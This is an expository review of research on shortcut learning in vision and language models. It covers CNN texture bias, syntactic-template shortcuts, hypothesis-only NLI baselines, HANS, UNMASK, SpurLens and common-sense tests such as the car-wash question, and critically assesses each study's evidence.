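In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, using images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. Researchers in the 2010s commonly assumed that the networks did so, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

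They started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, covering 16 categories, and used only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, combined these into 1,280 conflict images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

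Among the answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

To find out why the networks favoured texture, the researchers changed the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs, so the change in data caused the difference.

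Ordinary photographs may not push a network towards shape because it can score highly on them using small patches, without putting together an object's overall shape. In one experiment, a modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The same design did so for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures, even after training on them.

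### What the conflict score measures

Later researchers have questioned whether the conflict images support the claim about texture. With $n_s$ answers matching the shape and $n_t$ matching the texture, the usual score is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that this ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

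The images themselves also favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, and that the "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. It reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

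Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the researchers cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The weakness is not inherent in the architecture, because ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

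This method has its own problems. The researchers measured a filter with almost the same settings and found that it left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% figure may understate how much ResNet-50 depends on texture. Shuffled tiles also introduce edges that no photograph contains. The newer work casts doubt on the wider conclusion from 2018 that these networks rely mainly on texture when they classify ordinary photographs, but the networks' texture answers to the conflict images are not in dispute.

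Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in which shape and texture appear separately. On this test, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images. But a picture with only one cue shows whether a network can use that cue, not which cue it would follow if both were present. The shape and texture pictures also come from different categories, so some of the difference between the two sensitivities may arise because one set of categories is harder.

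On the 2018 images, the results for later models depend on how the models learned. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, and three DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone. All three DINOv2 models leaned significantly towards shape, but only one OpenCLIP model did. On the replacement test, all six models leaned significantly towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used its own conflict images and found that standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture, while training with language guidance moved them markedly towards shape.

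In models that take both images and text, the wording of the question can also influence the answer. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) asked such models specifically for the shape or the texture in a conflict image. The wording shifted their answers systematically but did not fundamentally change which cue they relied on. Their shape scores therefore depend partly on the prompt.

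### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In text, a sentence's grammatical pattern can act as a shortcut if it occurs mostly with one topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a pattern a syntactic template (a frequent sequence of parts of speech). In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located. It also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern.

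To control the link between template and subject, they built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts, each pairing two names such as Paris and France. The facts belonged to 17 types, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each type had its own template, worded neutrally so that it would not reveal the type. The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on these examples. OLMo-2 is an open family of language models. They tested each version with five kinds of prompt.

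| Prompt | Change from training | Example, to be completed with "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
| Synonym | similar words, same template | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonym | opposite words, same template | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
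| Disfluent | random words, same template | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |
| Paraphrase | same meaning, different template | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and" |

Each kind of prompt put a country pair, such as Paris and France, either in wording written for countries (within a subject) or in wording written for another type of fact, such as genres (across subjects). The table shows the share of correct completions in each setting, within a subject first, for the models that had also learned to follow instructions.

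| Prompt | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy on exact prompts fell from above 0.9 to 0.4–0.5, and the largest model's accuracy fell the most. Larger models handled paraphrases better within a subject, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost most of that advantage across subjects. The base models, which had no instruction training, also became less accurate on exact prompts, falling from 0.91–0.94 to 0.35–0.47.

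The wrong answers show what the models had learned. One prompt stated that a fundamental association links Catalonia "with its corresponding", and the expected answer was "Spain". The template belonged to facts about what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province". That answer is reasonable because the wording is neutral, and only the template indicates which fact about Catalonia is wanted. The experiment shows that a model will learn a fixed link between template and subject and act on it, but it is weaker evidence that the template overrides a clearly stated meaning.

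Shaib and colleagues base that stronger claim mainly on the antonym prompts, where models did almost as well as with the exact wording. But the example in the table is close to a double negative. To lack a detachment from something is to be attached to it, so "France" still fits. Accuracy never rose above 0.28 on the disfluent prompts, which keep the template but remove the meaning, so the template alone was usually not enough to produce the trained answer.

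The researchers also looked for the effect in finished models, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public training collection. They counted a template as within-subject for an example if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-subject if it had not. When models judged the sentiment of short messages from prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with within-subject templates and 0.48 with cross-subject ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. The sorting itself produces some of the drop, because a slight rewording of a failed prompt is likely to fail again. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

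### Camera traces and the strength of natural links

Experimenters can plant links between cues and labels that are far stronger than those in natural data, so the harm they measure may be far greater than the harm in practice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined both planted and natural links for cues that people can barely see. Camera settings and file compression leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels. Image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use, pick up these traces.

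For the planted version, the researchers defined 22 settings of JPEG compression and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so about 45 categories shared each setting. They gave a chosen percentage of the pictures their category's setting and the rest a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset, then classified test pictures by finding the most similar labelled pictures. In one test, the labelled pictures from the right category had the same compression as the test picture. In the other, those from the wrong categories did. The difference in accuracy measures how much compression interferes with matching pictures by content.

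The gap widened as the planted link grew stronger. The network's features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, although the researchers had planted neither, so the network had apparently become sensitive to faint pixel traces in general. Accuracy on the original test pictures barely changed under weak links but fell under strong ones. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same planted link, so an i.i.d. test would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

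A comparison of layers adds to Tsoy and Konstantinov's findings. Compression was easy to read from the features after two of the network's five blocks, whatever the training data. In the deeper blocks, it became harder to read in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet and easier in the network trained with a strong link. Deep layers can evidently discard a cue that doesn't help with the training task.

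Stojnić and colleagues measured natural links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The link between compression and category scored 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, compared with about 0.1 when the link is planted in 10% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had an accuracy gap of 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. These gaps are small, and the test deliberately sets compression or size against content.

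The natural link may not explain all of this sensitivity. A network trained on randomly compressed pictures could hardly detect compression, which the researchers take as evidence that the link in ordinary ImageNet matters. But random compression also teaches a network to ignore compression, whether or not the original pictures contained a link.

Photographs from the web give stronger evidence. The researchers used about 40 million captioned pictures whose files recorded the camera settings, and grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weakened (0.166), natural (0.255) or strengthened (0.396). Encoders trained with the strengthened link were the most affected by the camera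 and the worst at recognising content. Those trained with the weakened link recognised content best, so even the natural link did some harm.

Results like these establish cause and effect, but they do not show how common such links between cues and labels are in ordinary datasets. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird type in 95% of training images because the dataset's makers chose that figure. Stojnić and colleagues could measure naturally occurring links because cameras save their settings in the image file, but most cues are not recorded this way.

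## Tests that remove or alter part of the input

Researchers can plant a cue only if they control the training data, and for most models in use only the developer does. Two other designs work on models and benchmarks that already exist. In the first, the tester withholds a part of the input that the task requires. If accuracy stays above chance, a model can pass the benchmark without doing the task. In the second, the tester edits the input and checks whether the answer changes when it should and only then.

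### Answering half a question

The best-known tests that remove part of the input concern natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should rarely be enough to determine the answer.

In natural language inference, a classifier could often pick the right label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs. On SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, it got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got about 53%,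 compared with 35%.

The cues came from how people wrote the data. Paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They often made a contradiction by adding "no" or "never", and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs in a field, and the sample answers included "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI.

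In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to run the same kind of test on ten datasets. On the six below, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Collection | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
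| MultiNLI | workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates filled from linguistic annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | programs swapped words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On SPR, the network without premises beat the best published result for systems that had them (80.6%). On the other four collections, it gave the most common label every time. Those collections may still contain cues in the relation between the two sentences, such as how many words they share.

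As Poliak and colleagues note, a model may score well without the premise because it knows something about the world, so a high score is not always a sign of bad data. For example, one SciTail hypothesis states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model that knows this can reasonably guess the label.

Language models now generate much of the data that people used to write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of cue in inference data generated by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on another model's than on SNLI, so language models seem to share patterns of their own in their writing.

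### Whether the full model uses the cue

These scores are evidence about the datasets. They show that a model could ignore the premise, but the classifier that did so was built to ignore it. A model that sees both sentences might still use both.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models rely on cues in the hypothesis by splitting each test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard part, so this one must have got a good deal from the premise. The gap of 21 points could come from the cues, or the hard questions could be harder for other reasons. In *Partial-Input Baselines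 Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger argue that full models do use the premise.

Deleting the easy questions still leaves shortcuts in a test. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word appears only in the other two classes, and a model can use it to rule out contradiction.

The same test works for questions about images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, reported that Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of MMMU, a set of university-level questions with figures, without seeing any figure. They concluded that many questions do not need the picture and that some had probably leaked into training data. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) applied the test to medical benchmarks and found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still answered correctly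 without the image. A diagnosis can often be guessed from the patient's history, so this result mainly shows that the benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model reads scans.

### Mirrored arguments

To learn what a particular model does, the tester has to change its input. Niven and Kao did this for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to many tasks, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Each test question gives a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

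In its best run, BERT scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. When it was given only the two assumptions, without the argument, its best score was still 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the questions across the whole collection. In those questions, choosing the assumption with "not" was right 61% of the time. On the test questions, that choice was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

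Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every question, negating the claim so that the other assumption became correct. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. A model that uses only the assumptions picks the same one in both versions, so it gets exactly one of them right. If it scores 77% on the originals, it scores 23% on the copies and 50% overall. BERT averaged 50.4% on the doubled set, and its best run reached 53.3%.

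This is much stronger evidence than the score of 71%, because the model had the whole argument and still did not respond when the claim was reversed. It does not show that such models could not do the task, because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and failed to learn anything in a quarter of the original runs.

### Three rules of thumb in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, and they built a test set called HANS around three versions of this shortcut. The lexical overlap rule predicts entailment for any hypothesis made of words from the premise. The subsequence rule requires those words to be an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent rule further requires the run to be a complete phrase or clause. They wrote ten sentence templates for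 each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template.

For each rule, the table shows a wrong inference, the number of MultiNLI training examples that support and contradict the rule, and accuracy on the cases where the rule fails. The accuracies come from a 2026 rerun of BERT and RoBERTa in *UNMASK*. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was pretrained more extensively.

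| Rule | Wrong inference | For / against | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 5.3% | 40.7% |

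The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on these cases, where guessing would give 50%, and were almost always right where the rule holds. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models were following the rule, because a model that was merely confused by the odd sentences would not be wrong so consistently.

The training data contained 261 exceptions, but 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". A model can classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only one of the two sentences means contradiction, and still keep the first.

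BERT's 9.5% is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The same runs differed by a few tenths of a point on ordinary MultiNLI questions, so the larger spread here is an example of underspecification.

### Padded arithmetic and extra legs

The inference tests date from when researchers trained a separate model for each task. To test general language models, researchers usually make a change that should not affect how a problem is solved. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school word problems into templates whose names and numbers they could replace. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. In a second version, they added a remark that had no bearing on the answer. One problem about a man picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted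 the five. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Changing the numbers is the cleaner of the two edits, though new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Adding the remark changes what a reader may expect, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, and a pupil might wonder whether the small kiwis count. The drop in accuracy after the remark is added therefore reflects both poor reasoning and reasonable guesses about what the question means.

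Those figures describe models from 2024. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists rewording and irrelevant detail among the causes of errors in language models, but the study it cites for irrelevant detail is from 2023. Neither source shows how models from 2026 would do. A fair test of newer models would need new templates, because the old ones have been public long enough to end up in training data.

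A tester can alter a picture of a familiar object so that relying on memory gives the wrong answer. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked leading models to count things such as the legs of an animal with an extra leg, or the stripes on a sports logo with a fourth stripe added. The models averaged 17% accuracy across seven kinds of image. A model that answers "four" for a dog with five legs probably relied on the usual number of legs, but it might just be bad at counting thin, overlapping shapes. Testing it on the unaltered picture cannot show which explanation is right, because it could answer correctly from memory. Objects with no usual number of parts would make a better comparison.

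Minimal pairs about everyday situations, such as the couch and the lamp, apply the same principle to common sense.

### How UNMASK finds and checks a shortcut

For all these tests, a person first had to think of the cue. *UNMASK* automates that step for text classifiers, then checks each cue it suggests by editing the input. It works as follows on MultiNLI.

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 sentence pairs, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 patterns.
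2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description and sends faulty code back for repair. The program merges near-duplicates. 172 patterns remained.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label, first on one part of the sample and then again on the part held back. The ten highest-ranked survivors go forward.
4. The method takes the pairs where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier still gives the associated label too often. All ten patterns passed, for both BERT and RoBERTa.
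5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses.

The third step measures association by an odds ratio. If a pattern $b$ goes with a label $y$, this is

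$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(y\mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not }y\mid b)}{P(y\mid \text{not }b)\,/\,P(\text{not }y\mid \text{not }b)}.$$

Contradictions make up 53% of the pairs with a negation in the hypothesis and about 28% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.86. Five of the ten patterns appear here, with the average percentage-point change in BERT's probability after the edit.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
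|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "All", "always" or "every" in premise, "no", "none" or "never" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

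BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The method was not given the overlap and negation cues that earlier researchers had found by hand, but it identified them.

The last row is weak evidence that a strong association in the data need not lead to a shortcut in the model, although the paper takes it as proof. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, about as much as for negation, but the test had only 27 edited pairs and roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa's result in the row above is better evidence because it is based on 78 pairs and shows practically no change.

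### What else an edit changes

An edit meant to remove one pattern can also remove others. In an *UNMASK* example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o removed the contrast between "all" and "no one" by deleting "all" twice from the premise and replacing "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown" in the hypothesis. These edits removed four of the ten patterns at once. *UNMASK* acknowledges that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

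An edit can also change an example's meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 45 kept their label under a strict reading. The other five had weaker wording, such as "rarely" instead of "never". If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.9 to 0.1 for those pairs, these edits alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as the effect reported for negation.

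BERT and RoBERTa were tested on the same edited sentences, and for three of the patterns only BERT became less confident. If the edits had weakened the contradictions, RoBERTa's confidence should have fallen too. Removing words such as "terrible" from film reviews while keeping the verdict changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, so rewriting does not always lower confidence.

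*UNMASK* also requires a judgment about what counts as a shortcut, which its code cannot make. On a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, six of its ten patterns were mentions of groups, such as religious or racial terms, which should not trigger a toxicity filter on their own. But the pattern with the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, was insults like "idiot" and "stupid". This pattern passed the causal check, yet it is hardly a shortcut, because most people would want a filter to detect insults.

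Shortcuts that no short line of code can express, such as a bias towards certain topics or styles, escape the method altogether.

### SpurLens and the missing fire hydrant

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar search for models that take images and text. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks a large set of photographs by how clearly each one shows the road. The model being tested then answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the hydrant for each of the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. The gap for that cue is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two ends, and *SpurLens* keeps the cue with the largest gap for each object.

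Photographs with a hydrant test whether the model recognizes it, and photographs without one test whether the model hallucinates, meaning that it reports an object that isn't there. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, averaged over kinds of object.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
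|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Qwen3.5, from 2026, has smaller gaps here than the older models, but its hallucination rate on a subset of ImageNet still rose from 1.9% to 18.8% when the cue was present. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

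Keeping only the largest gap inflates the numbers. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time whatever the background, and 20 cues with no effect are each tested on 100 photographs at each end. If the gaps were independent, chance alone would make the largest about 8 points, so the 10.5 points for Qwen3.5 look less impressive. For a hallucination rate of 2%, the same calculation gives only about 4 points, so the hallucination results are more reliable. However, Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and report that the signal is statistically significant.

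*SpurLens* also compares unaltered photographs, which may differ in more than the cue being tested. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be smaller, darker or half hidden as well as far from a road. *UNMASK* argues that a gap found this way measures correlation, not the cue's own contribution.

In a further experiment that comes closer to an edit, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the image patches containing the object before the model processed the picture. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without. However, the deleted patches trace the object's outline, so some of its shape may have survived. When the whole picture was black, Qwen2-VL reported the object 5.5% of the time and LLaVA never did. A black picture has no scene to prompt a "yes", so some of these errors must start with the question.

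## Common-sense tests of language models

Minimal pairs about everyday situations go back to "The Winograd Schema Challenge" (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012). Each question in the challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how objects fit into containers.

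Scoring the sentences separately loses the benefit of pairing them, because a model that ignores the changed word still gets half the answers right, as BERT did on the mirrored arguments. A model that gets both sentences right in 40% of the pairs and ignores the changed word in the rest scores 70%.

Experts had to write the original schemas by hand, so there were few of them. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 similar problems, then used adversarial filtering to discard those that simple classifiers could answer from surface patterns. In *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. A language model wrote the false continuations, and adversarial filtering kept those that fooled other models. People scored above 95% and the best models of the time below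 48%.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading language models now score near human level on most of the older collections. These scores do not establish whether the models have common sense. A filter removes only the cues that its own classifiers can use, so others may remain, as they did after the easy inference questions were deleted. The questions have also been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. And a Winograd question names both candidate objects and asks the reader to choose between them, so the model never has to notice that an unmentioned fact matters.

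### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted four chat assistants' replies to a one-line question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company whose software connects developers to many vendors' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. Only 11 of the 53 models chose "drive", the right answer, on the first run. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and five were right all ten times.

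| Right answers in 10 runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including GLM-4.7 (6), Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. A model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right in about one test in nine, and a model that is right 20% of the time will get all ten wrong equally often.

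Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on its first run, giving the reason that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it gave the same reason but chose "walk" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten runs, although every other Gemini 2 model failed the first run. It may have taken the car into account, or it may just tend to answer "drive", and a single question cannot show which.

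Wunderlich also had the polling firm Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Some of the people may have tapped a button without reading properly, but the result is still a reason to doubt that everybody finds such questions easy.

### One hundred brainteasers

Tang built BrainBench to see how far these failures extend beyond one question. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, and each category targets a different kind of mistake. In one question, a boat needs repair and its owner asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. In another, somebody whose internet is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or ring the provider. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered the questions without special instructions, and a language model marked the answers.

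Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with its thinking mode and 70.7% without it, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%. The two hardest categories, with an average score of 40% across the eight models, were questions like the one about the boat and questions about what somebody could see from a given position.

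The category scores are based on very little data, with only five questions per category. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300 answers per model, which implies three runs. If so, each model gave 15 answers per category, and one answer changes a category score by 6.7 points. Extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the boat category by 6.7 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 13.3, which would be one and two answers respectively. The largest loss that Tang attributes to "overthinking", 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, would be four answers.

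BrainBench also has no human baseline. Tang designed the questions to be trivial for adults but did not test them on people. All eight models got the same three questions wrong every time. The models may share a blind spot, or the answer key may be debatable. Only testing the questions on people could show which explanation is right.

### Walking to coffee and walking to the car wash

Li and colleagues, whose couch and lamp appeared earlier, wanted to know how a model weighs the distance against the hidden constraint. They used seven models with public weights, because researchers can read exact probabilities from such models. After each question they added a marker for the final answer and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

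$$s(d)=\ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}.$$

A positive score means that the model prefers walking at distance $d$. The distance varied in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, while for the car wash it is always "drive".

If the constraint governed the decision, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected a flat curve in that case. If the constraint were only one consideration among others, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount $\delta$:

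$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta.$$

The results fit the second description. The two curves had similar S-shapes in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift | First distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
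| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score falls from 8.4 for coffee to 4.9 for the car wash. The constraint therefore divides the odds in favour of walking by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, from more than 4,000:1 to about 134:1. The model responds to the need for the car, but not enough to stop favouring walking.

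GPT-OSS-120B prefers driving to the car wash at every distance, but its shift towards driving when the errand changes from coffee to the car wash is no larger than average. It only slightly favours walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift is enough to make it prefer driving. Someone who tested it only on the car wash question would therefore conclude that it understands the problem, which its preference curves do not support.

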